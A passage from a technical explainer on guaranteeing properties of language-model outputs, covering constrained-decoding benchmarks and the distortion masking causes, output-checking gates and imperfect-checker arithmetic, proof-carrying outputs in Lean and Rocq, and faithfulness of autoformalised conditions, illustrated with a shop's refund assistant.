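| None (schema in the prompt) | – | 38% | – | 13% |
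| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

The open-source engines all ran the same small Llama model and had 40 seconds to compile each schema and another 40 to generate a record. The gap between "accepted" and "valid" therefore includes records that timed out, and timeouts were Outlines' main problem. OpenAI's service used its own model, so its row is not directly comparable. It rejected most of these schemas, but its output almost always matched the ones it accepted. On simple function-calling schemas, which are closer to the refund record, the open-source engines produced valid records for 93% to 96% of schemas, compared with 90% without an engine.

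For a shop, an engine that refuses a schema is better than one that silently allows invalid records, because the programmer sees the error and can simplify the schema. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and allowed invalid records in only one. XGrammar had compilation errors in three categories and allowed invalid records in 38.

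The problem persists in later versions. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues tested XGrammar 0.2.8 on 305 schemas that their own compiler, DConstrain, had rejected because of two difficult features. XGrammar accepted 298 of them. For 124 of these, a search found a complete record that XGrammar allows but the schema forbids. One schema, for example, requires a value to match exactly one of several types, including "integer" and "number", but XGrammar allowed 0, which matches both. These schemas were unusually hard, and the search did not measure how often a model would write such records. DConstrain compiled 81.4% of a larger set of 5,754 schemas and rejected the rest.

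*ExtractBench* tested large schemas for extracting data from documents and found that the constrained modes of three commercial providers produced a smaller share of valid outputs than putting the schema in the prompt. Each mode supports only part of JSON Schema.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to constrained decoding for JSON. In Geng and colleagues' tests on the 30–100-field schemas, the same model took 16.7 milliseconds per token without constraints, 29.1 with llama.cpp, 46.6 with Outlines and 7.6 with Guidance. Outlines also needed 8 seconds to compile each schema. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it can insert characters without running the model where the schema determines what comes next.

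XGrammar-2, a 2026 successor to XGrammar, cut compilation time for function-calling tasks from over a second to about 10 milliseconds, and complete requests took at most 6% longer than without constraints. However, *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) measured a two- to ninefold slowdown when XGrammar-2 enforced grammars for two programming languages, C++ and a variant of Python.

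### Enforcing the refund assistant's conditions

The engine can compile FORM directly from the schema if it supports every schema feature the shop uses. For WORDING, the engine can run the banned-phrase automaton on the message and allow a token only if both the automaton and the schema parser accept it. The automaton reads characters, so it blocks a banned phrase however the phrase is split into tokens. This combination creates no dead ends, because the model can always close the quotation mark and end the message.

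The automaton must check the decoded message, which is what the customer sees. JSON allows any letter to be written as a numeric code, so `\u0072efund` displays as "refund". A mask based only on the raw text would let through a banned phrase written this way.

ORDER and AMOUNT depend on the shop's database, which no fixed grammar contains. The shop can look up the customer's orders before generation starts and write them into the schema for that one request. If the customer has bought a kettle for $40 and a lamp for $15, the schema allows either order 48213 with an amount up to 40.00 or order 48377 with an amount up to 15.00. Once the model has written the order number, the mask applies the matching limit. XGrammar-2 does something similar for calls to software tools, using the name of the tool the model has chosen to select the schema for the rest of the call.

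The mask is then only as current as the lookup. If another refund for the kettle goes through while the model is writing, the limit of 40.00 is out of date, so the shop still needs to check the database when it pays. Rules about the order in which an agent may take actions raise further problems, which require a monitor.

A record can satisfy all four conditions and still be wrong. The model could write 4.00 for the returned kettle, or refund the lamp instead, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores value accuracy separately from schema compliance. A mask can even hide an error. If a customer asks about an order from a different shop, the schema above still forces the model to name the kettle or the lamp, unless the shop adds a third alternative for "no matching order".

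## How constrained decoding changes what the model says

Constrained decoding ensures that an output is valid, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. A reply that the unconstrained model would almost never write can become the most probable one under a mask. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard formulation of this problem, in which the goal is to sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. If the unconstrained model is ten times as likely to write one valid reply as another, the constrained model should be too.

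Let P(w) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the complete output w, and let Z be the total probability of all the valid outputs. The target distribution is

P*(w) = P(w) / Z if w is in L, and P*(w) = 0 otherwise.

Generating without a mask and discarding every invalid output gives exactly this distribution. Masking does not, because it rescales the probabilities at every step. Let α_t be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. Masking divides the probability of the chosen token by α_t, so it produces a valid output w of n tokens with probability

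Q(w) = P(w) / (α_1 × α_2 × … × α_n).

The target distribution divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, Z, whereas masking divides it by a number that depends on the output. Masking most increases the probability of outputs for which it removed the most probability during generation.

### A five-bit example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Park and colleagues. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The condition allows only 0s after an initial 0, but any bits after an initial 1. This leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The unconstrained model gives each of them probability 1/32, so each should have probability 1/17 under the target.

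At the first step, the mask allows both bits, and the software draws 0 half the time. After an initial 0, the mask removes 1 at every remaining step, so the software has to write four more 0s. Masking produces 00000 with probability 1/2 and each other valid string with probability 1/32. The formula for Q gives the same result for 00000, since α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the next four, so Q(00000) = (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2.

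Park and colleagues observed the effect in Mixtral, an open model. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, it wrote one about 90% of the time without constraints. When they enforced the five-bit grammar with a mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because many runs started with 0 and had to finish as 00000.

### Weighting each token by its chance of success

Masking goes wrong at the first bit. The model gives 0 and 1 the same probability, but a string that starts with 0 will seldom turn out valid. Let h(y) be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from the text y, ends with a valid output. Alpay and Senturk call h the survival function. The probability that the next token is v and that the output ends up valid is p(v | y) × h(yv). Dividing by h(y), the probability that the output ends up valid at all, gives the correct probability for the next token:

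P*(v | y) = p(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y).

In the example, a string that starts with 0 is valid only if the model writes four more 0s, so h(0) = 1/16. Every string that starts with 1 is valid, so h(1) = 1. Before the first bit, h is 17/32. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore (1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

Masking amounts to setting h to 1 for every allowed token, which ignores how probable a valid completion is as long as one exists. For the refund assistant, enforcing WORDING this way could make violations of TRUTH much more common. Suppose the shop bans the phrase "has been approved", and half of the assistant's messages begin "Your refund has been". After those words, the model gives probability 0.96 to "approved", 0.03 to "sent" and 0.01 to "denied". The other half of the messages never contain the banned phrase. Without a mask, 0.5% of customers would be told wrongly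 that their refund had been denied. The target raises this to about 1%, but masking raises it to 12.5%, because removing "approved" leaves "denied" with a quarter of the probability after that opening.

Computing h exactly is usually impractical. It is a sum over every possible continuation, and a neural network's probability for each later token depends on all the text before it, so the software can't break the sum into small reusable parts. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that the problem is hard for context-free grammars in general, even if the model ignores context. An algorithm that computes h for such a model could also count the valid strings of a given length, and no known algorithm does this for every context-free grammar in time polynomial in the length. If a condition allows few enough outputs, the software can compute h by going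 through all of them, as Nie and colleagues did for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings.

### The projection tax

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how far masking moves a model from its unconstrained behaviour. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For masking, it equals

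D(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[ log(1/α_1) + log(1/α_2) + … + log(1/α_n) ],

where E_Q is the average over outputs generated with the mask. Reddy and colleagues call this sum the projection tax. Each step adds to it whenever the model gives some probability to tokens that the mask removes.

Part of the tax is unavoidable, because any method that writes only valid outputs must depart from a model that sometimes writes invalid ones. Since P(w) = Z × P*(w) for every valid output, the tax splits into two terms:

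D(Q ‖ P) = log(1/Z) + D(Q ‖ P*).

Only D(Q ‖ P*) measures distortion of the target. In the five-bit example, the tax is 2 bits, of which 0.91 come from the condition and 1.09 from masking.

A high tax therefore does not prove distortion. Suppose the model gives an opening brace a probability of 0.01, but no other token may come first. This step adds about 6.6 bits to the tax, even though the brace comes first every time under both masking and the target distribution. The brace may still make the model's answers worse, because the model must continue from an opening it would rarely have chosen. Weighting tokens by h cannot fix this, because the target distribution has the same problem.

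### When the distortion is negligible

Masking has little effect on the odds if the model already writes valid outputs nearly all the time. No α_t exceeds 1, so masking never makes a valid output less probable than it was without the mask. Masking can therefore misplace at most 1 − Z of the total probability. If the refund assistant, given the schema in its prompt, writes a valid record 99% of the time for some request, masking moves the probability of any particular mistake at most one percentage point from its target value. The shop can estimate Z by running the model without a mask and measuring the share of records that are valid.

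Masking can preserve the correct probabilities even when Z is low. Alpay and Senturk prove that it does so at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of survival, which is always true when only one token, such as a brace, is allowed. They also show that the divergence at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest survival chances. Nie and colleagues report that these chances are often nearly equal for simple patterns and permissive schemas, but not for nested structures or short lists of permitted values.

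The distortion can be extreme when Z is low and survival chances are unequal. Nie and colleagues measured it as the largest difference between the probabilities that masking and the target give to any set of outputs. When the open model Qwen3-8B generated strings of balanced brackets, the difference was 0.996 out of a possible 1. Without a mask, the model wrote a valid string about once in ten million attempts. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the difference ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

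### Effects on the quality of answers

Distortion can lead to wrong answers in code completion. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who needs the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask allows the token `matrix` because `matrix_power` begins with it. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.59% to `rank`, but the mask removes it. As a result, masking produces `matrix_power` with probability 57.70%.

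AdapTrack, the method in the paper, lets the software go back to earlier tokens. When nearly all the probability after `matrix_` turns out to be on an invalid name, AdapTrack lowers the probability of `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with probability 0.91%, the ratio of the new probability to the old, and otherwise draws a different token. The table gives the share of tasks that models solved with their single most probable answer.

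| Task and model | No mask | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed library functions, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Library functions in real code, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| General programming (HumanEval), Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| General programming (MBPP), StarCoder2 7B | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The large gain on the test with renamed functions is not typical, because the researchers designed that test to provoke the problem. On general programming, the gains were a few points. In the last row, both constrained methods did worse than no mask. Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the checker, and reweighting cannot recover correct programs that a checker rejects.

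Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Adding a mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model fell from 76.0% with a plain prompt to 70.8% with the JSON prompt and 47.6% with the mask. Reddy and colleagues blame the low probability the models gave to the permitted tokens. But a model without a mask can write out its working in prose before it answers, so some of the drop may come from losing that freedom.

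One remedy is draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the final record with the draft in view while a mask enforces the format. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both valid and correct rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the smallest model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Averaged over the six models, a majority vote among 13 masked answers scored about 73%, while a single draft followed by a masked record scored about 78%.

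Masks can also improve results when the format is unfamiliar. In the same study, the models translated sentences into formal logic. With instructions in the prompt, at most 1% of their answers were valid and correct, compared with 15% to 23% with a mask. On GSM8K, by contrast, the largest model did better with the prompt alone (91.1%) than with a mask (86.4%).

The name of a JSON field can affect the model's answer. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) had seven models solve problems in a JSON record with one field for the working and another for the answer. Le then renamed the first field from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. When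 the prompt also contained this sentence, the Llama model reached 68.5%. On MATH500, the new name alone had a statistically clear effect on only two models, lowering the accuracy of both.

The mask forces the model to write the field name, which then influences what the model writes next, as any other text would. Renaming a field changes the target distribution itself, so the effect would remain even if the software computed h perfectly. A shop that renames a field in its refund schema should repeat its accuracy tests, even though FORM requires the same structure as before.

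All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Constrained decoding can distort output less in stronger models that more often write valid records unaided, because their Z is higher, but the wording of a field may still affect what they write.

### Comparing the remedies

Some methods reach the target exactly by rejecting some valid outputs. In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) generate an output with a mask and accept it with probability α_1 × α_2 × … × α_n. This cancels the factor that masking introduced, so the accepted outputs have the right proportions. In the five-bit example, the software accepts every string that starts with 1 but only one in 16 copies of 00000. The average number of attempts is 1/Z, the same as for generating without a mask and discarding invalid outputs.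 But every masked attempt is valid, so if the software reaches a limit on attempts, it can still choose among further masked outputs with approximately correct odds. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes another exact method, which wastes fewer attempts by avoiding beginnings it has found to be invalid, and reports that this method is more efficient than earlier exact ones.

Other methods estimate h from earlier samples. ASAp, the algorithm of Park and colleagues, starts as ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of h along that path. The estimates become exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp is slow when a model can make many different errors, because ASAp has to encounter each one.

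SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, does the learning in advance. For each grammar, the researchers generated 1,000 outputs without a mask, noted which were valid, and trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. In tests with Mistral-7B, a simple version of SHIM came closer to the target than masking on 12 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, and reduced the average KL divergence from 0.16 to 0.04. An output took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM was also closer than masking on three of four database queries, but further away on the fourth. The tests did not measure whether the answers were right.

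Estimates that need less computation can widen the gap from the target. When Nie and colleagues looked just one token ahead, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.36 on bracket strings but rose from 0.58 to 0.62 on a small JSON format.

An operator who can retrain the model can also use reinforcement learning to adapt it to a grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) did this and improved the results of masking by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, with no extra computation at generation time.

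All the methods in the table write only valid outputs, so they differ in cost and in how closely they follow the target.

| Method | Extra cost compared with masking | Guarantee about the odds among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting masked outputs at random | 1/Z attempts on average | Exact if there is no limit on attempts |
| ASAp | Many samples; over five times the time per output in one test | Exact only in the limit |
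| AdapTrack | About 20% to 60% more runs of the model | Correct ratios among outputs explored so far |
| SHIM | 1,000 training outputs per grammar, then little | None |
| Draft first | A second text for every answer | None; the aim is a better answer |
| GrammarRL | Retraining the model | None |

An exact method would prevent the surge in false denials that the banned phrase causes in the refund assistant, but it would not correct a model that already tends to write the wrong amount. Having the model write a draft first might help with the amount, because it could work out which order the customer means. The shop could also drop the mask, check each finished record and request a new one when the check fails. This would not distort the odds among valid records.

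## Checking a finished output before release

A gate that checks only finished outputs does not need the model's token probabilities, so it can work with any model, including one available only through a provider's service. The drawback is that the model has to finish a draft before the gate can reject it.

### Release, repair, retry or refuse

For each request, the software runs this loop:

1. The model writes a complete draft.
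2. The gate runs its checkers on the draft.
3. If every checker accepts the draft, the gate releases it.
4. If any checker rejects it, the software repairs the draft or asks the model for a new one, and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of attempts, it refuses the request.

Repaired drafts have to go through every check again, because fixing one fault can create another. Suppose the assistant writes a refund record of $45 for the $40 kettle and a message confirming $45. If code then lowers the amount in the record to 40.00, the record satisfies AMOUNT but the message becomes false. Refusals also need care, because "a member of staff will contact you today" is true only if someone does.

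A contract layer is a reusable way to program this loop. The name comes from Design by Contract, a method in which programmers state what must hold before a component runs and after it finishes. Leoveanu-Condrei's layer can test the request as well as the output, so the shop could require that a request identify a customer before the model drafts anything. Each retry prompt includes all earlier error messages, to make the model less likely to alternate between two mistakes. If every attempt fails, the layer can return a safe default, such as a refund of 0.00 and a referral to staff.

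Leoveanu-Condrei proposes comparing such systems by the share of runs in which every condition holds, but reports no measurements. The paper estimates this share by multiplying the pass rates of separate groups of conditions, which is correct only if failures in different groups are unrelated.

### Combining several checkers

The refund gate can start with the checkers that use the least compute, running the schema validator and the phrase search before the database lookups. More complicated conditions may need a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or shows that none exist. If a customer paid with a gift card and two credit cards and has already returned some items, a solver can determine whether the refund can be split without overpaying any card. If the output is code, the checker can be a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results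 with the expected ones, but misses any fault that those inputs do not trigger.

If each checker is sound for its own condition and the gate requires all of them to accept, the gate is sound for all the conditions together. But each extra checker can block valid drafts. If their errors are independent, ten checkers that each wrongly block 1% of valid drafts will together block 9.6% of them.

Checkers are most useful together when they catch different faults. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite functions from CPython in Lean. CPython is the program that runs most Python code, and Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Tests compared each Lean version with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Lean's proof checker then verified theorems about the Lean version, and a second agent reviewed the work. The proof checker was needed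 because tests could not establish a theorem about every input, but it could not detect a Lean version that behaved differently from Python, so the tests checked for that. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed all three checks, and the work had produced 418 reports of bugs in Python.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

The shop has exact checkers for four of its conditions. For TRUTH, it would have to use an imperfect one, such as a second language model. Let v be the share of drafts that are valid, a the probability that the checker accepts a valid draft, and b the probability that it accepts an invalid one. The share of released outputs that are invalid is then

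(1 − v)b / (va + (1 − v)b).

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of valid drafts and 5% of invalid ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts.

| | 90% of drafts are valid | 20% of drafts are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid drafts released | 855 | 190 |
| Invalid drafts released | 5 | 40 |
| Invalid share of released outputs | 0.6% | 17% |

With the same checker, a far larger share of released outputs is invalid for the weaker model, because many more of its drafts are invalid to begin with. The checker multiplies the odds that an output is valid by a/b, which is 19 here. This raises the odds from 9:1 to 171:1 for the stronger model, but only from 1:4 to 19:4 for the weaker one. To bring the weaker model's invalid share down to 1%, the shop would need a checker that accepts only about 0.24% of invalid drafts.

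Retries increase the number of releases, both valid and invalid, but the share that is invalid stays the same if every attempt has the same chance of being valid and the checker's errors are independent across attempts. When 20% of drafts are valid, one attempt per request gives 230 releases per 1,000 requests, 40 of them invalid. Allowing up to three attempts gives about 543 releases, 95 of them invalid.

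Retries also raise the invalid share when some requests are harder than others, as they are in practice. Suppose the model always answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong. With one attempt each, 0.6% of released outputs are invalid, as before. The easy requests mostly pass the first time, so most retries go to the hard ones. With up to three attempts, the gate releases about 14 invalid outputs and the share rises to 1.6%. With unlimited attempts, the gate eventually releases a wrong answer to all 100 hard requests, as many as customers would get without a gate. This example is extreme, but even strong current models get some questions wrong on every run.

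Sending the checker's objections back to the model can make the next draft more likely to be valid. It can also steer the model towards faults that the checker misses. If the checker flags "we have refunded $40", the model may write "your $40 is on its way", which is also false if nobody has sent the money.

A sound checker avoids these problems because, when b is zero, no invalid output gets through, however weak the model is and however many attempts it makes. The only drawback for the shop is more attempts and more refusals.

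### Letting checkers vote

A team can also combine several imperfect checkers of the same condition by putting their verdicts to a vote. The table assumes that 20% of drafts are valid, that each checker accepts 95% of valid drafts and 5% of invalid ones, and that the checkers make mistakes independently.

| Rule for release | Valid drafts accepted | Invalid drafts accepted | Invalid share of released outputs |
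|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 95% | 5% | 17% |
| At least two of three accept | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three accept | 85.7% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

Independence between checkers is a strong assumption. Three copies of one language model with the same instructions will probably make many of the same mistakes, and even different models can rely on the same wrong document. Suppose 2% of invalid drafts fool all three checkers because they repeat an error in the shop's own returns page. Even if all other mistakes are independent, 8.5% of the outputs released by a unanimous vote will be invalid, compared with 0.06% in the table. Adding more checkers that consult the same page would not help. Before relying on a vote, the shop should measure how often its checkers wrongly accept the same draft.

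### Which check does the work: an oncology gate

Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, measured what each part of a three-part gate contributed. They had language models write synthetic lung-cancer records for training another model to read cancer stages from doctors' notes. Doctors use three values to describe how far a cancer has spread: T for the tumour itself, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for distant spread. A fixed table converts these into a stage from I to IV, so a program can check whether the stage in a record matches its T, N and M values.

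The full gate admitted a record only if it met three conditions:

- Schema: all eight required sections are present and filled in.
- Ontology: at least one term matches SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of more than 360,000 clinical concepts.
- Logic: a cancer with distant spread has stage IV, and a record with T, N and M values also has a stage.

The study was an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one does. Three models each wrote records with no gate, with the schema check alone, with the schema and ontology checks, and with all three checks. Each condition had 512 records covering the same 32 combinations of T, N and M. Without a gate, 29.9% of records failed the schema check and 20.1% failed the logic check. The full gate admitted 340 of 512 records, or 66.4%. The table shows which check rejected the rest, with the checks applied from left to right.

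| Model | Records | Rejected by schema | Rejected by ontology | Rejected by logic | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 192 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 168 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | 192 | 148 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | 512 | 148 | 24 | 0 | 340 |

All the schema rejections came from ClinicalCamel, which was trained on medical text and was bad at following the format. GPT-4o probably benefited from running in a mode that enforces JSON.

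The logic check rejected no additional records because it ran after the schema check. The pass rates imply that 117 records failed the logic check, all of them from ClinicalCamel, and that all 117 had already failed the schema check. If the logic check had run first, it would have rejected those 117 and left 31 for the schema check to reject. Some of the 117 may have failed only because they had no stage, which one of the two logic rules requires. Challa and colleagues applied a fuller set of staging rules to the records that passed the schema check and found no contradictions. They recommend keeping the logic check in case another model writes complete records with impossible stages.

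The 24 ontology rejections are also hard to interpret, because every Llama record passed the ontology check in the matched run with only the schema and ontology checks.

These results also show how far off Leoveanu-Condrei's multiplication can be. In the full-gate run, 71.1% of records passed the schema check, 95.3% passed the ontology check and 77.1% passed the logic check. Multiplying these rates predicts that 52% would pass all three, but 66.4% did, because the schema and logic failures fell on the same records.

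In a further condition, adding medical abstracts to the prompt raised the share of Llama's records that passed the full gate from 87.5% to 100% but lowered ClinicalCamel's from 22.9% to 13.8%. The effect of a prompt change on the pass rate can therefore depend on the model.

Challa and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on the records from each condition. On 737 real lung-cancer notes, none of the models predicted T, N or M more accurately than always guessing the most common value. On 3,161 notes about various cancers, all the models clearly beat that baseline for T, including the one trained on ungated records. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so a small benefit from gating could have gone unnoticed. None of the three checks tested for variety, and the researchers suggest that the synthetic records were too uniform to prepare a model for real notes.

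### Outputs that carry a proof

A program can check a proof that a particular script will never delete the order database, even though no program can decide this for every script. The shop can ask the model for both a script and a proof, and release the script only if the proof is correct. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. Such a gate is sound if the proof system is, but it is not permissive, because it also blocks harmless scripts for which the model has found no proof.

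A proof can be checked mechanically even if it was very hard to find. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an especially good use of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The valid parts of failed attempts can be worth keeping. Anthropic reports that when its Claude model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, but about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from those attempts.

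In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A person or a model can build the object in any way. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then uses fixed rules to check that the object has the stated type. For the statement 2 + 2 = 4, a valid proof is `rfl`, which asserts that both sides compute to the same value. The kernel computes both sides and accepts the proof, but it would reject `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. The kernel checks long proofs the same way, including the theorems they use.

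### What a checked proof still relies on

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it, and the proof's axioms. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, as an Ethereum Foundation review of another Lean project explains. An author could therefore declare the desired conclusion as an axiom. An author could also use the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals either problem by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, including the one behind `sorry`.

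Sonny wrote seven small Lean files for *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* to show what can get past the usual checks. All seven build without errors, but only one contains a genuine proof. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. The axiom list exposes two of the six fakes. A third bypasses the kernel during the build, so Sonny had to replay the proof through the kernel to catch it. The other three give misleading definitions to familiar symbols or words, which only a person who reads the definitions will notice. These three pass every automated check, including one by a separate kernel written in Rust, because both kernels check the same misleading statement.

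The part that people have to read can be much shorter than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules describing how the processor works. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the result covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

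Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, builds an audit of these assumptions into the gate. A certificate is valid only if it passes two checks:

1. The kernel accepts the proof.
2. The axiom list contains no `sorry`, and nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and assumptions that the system has openly declared.

Koomullil audited 46 theorems and definitions, 17 of which depended on no axioms. Some of the others rest on declared assumptions that include judgements by a model or a person, such as whether a document contradicts a claim. In those cases, the certificate proves that the conclusion holds if the judgements are right.

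In one use, a model splits an answer into claims and judges how strongly the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. The gate blocks the answer if the total weight of claims with evidence against them exceeds a limit. A score that counts only support can miss such claims. In Koomullil's example, a medical recommendation claims that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, and it scores 95% for support even though the drug's label contradicts that claim. The proof guarantees that the gate applies the limit correctly, but the verdict would still be wrong if the model misjudged the label.

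Koomullil tested this gate on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several documents, after planting contradictions. The gate caught all of them and blocked 6.4% of good answers. A method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses twice before this final run. Contradictions that arise naturally may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

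The system can also repair an answer by removing the claims it cannot certify and releasing the rest, with a log of what it removed. This would work well for a refund message that promises an impossible delivery date. But it could harm the customer if the removed sentence explained their right to a cash refund.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

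The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test became a formal statement that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote proofs of 239 such statements, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. A proof can cover them all by reasoning about the program's instructions, for example by showing that a loop never reads past the end of its buffer, whatever the input contains. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.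 Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the corrected version.

The guarantee covers only the functions that the fuzz tests call, and a library can return a wrong result without crashing. For one component, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows its published standard. The 239 statements assume that the program runs in a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory and loads no other libraries while running. They also rely on a model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor design, so they do not cover faulty hardware. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

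Suppose the shop uses one of these libraries to read receipts that customers upload. To rely on the proof, it would have to reject files of 64 megabytes or more and run the exact program that Claude verified. Most shops could not run that program, because their servers use x86 or ARM processors. Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but ties each proof to one processor design. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a similar proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux, and notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

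## Writing a requirement as a formal condition

A gate enforces the formal condition it is given, so its guarantee depends on how well that condition captures the requirement. The shop's requirements start as sentences, such as "don't refund more than the customer paid". A programmer or a language model then has to turn each sentence into a formal statement. When a model does this, researchers call it autoformalisation.

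Let R be the set of outputs that meet the original requirement as intended, and L the set that meet the formal condition. The condition is faithful if L = R. If L contains outputs outside R, the condition is too weak, and even a gate that is sound for it can release outputs the requirement was meant to block. If R contains outputs outside L, the condition is too strong, and such a gate will block outputs that meet the requirement. A condition can have both faults at once.

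Proof checkers such as Lean's kernel cannot detect either fault because they receive only the formal statement and its proof, not the original sentence.

### How a false step becomes provable

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example from school mathematics. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because 3^(x+2) = 3^x × 3^2 = 5 × 9. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Tolmach and Klaus write out the result as follows:

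`theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51`

The first bracket declares x as a natural number, the second contains the assumption 3^x = 5, and the conclusion follows the last colon. The original step did not restrict x to natural numbers.

No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3^x is 1 or 3 when x is 0 or 1, and at least 9 when x is 2 or more. A counterexample to the theorem would be an x that meets the assumption but not the conclusion, so none exists and the theorem is true. The proof derives a contradiction from the assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction. The same proof would work if the conclusion were 3^(x+2) = 52, or even 0 = 1.

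If x can be any real number, the assumption holds for x ≈ 1.465. For that x, 3^(x+2) is 45, so the theorem with 51 is false and has no proof. When the researchers gave Kimina the correct step, with 45, it did declare x to be real.

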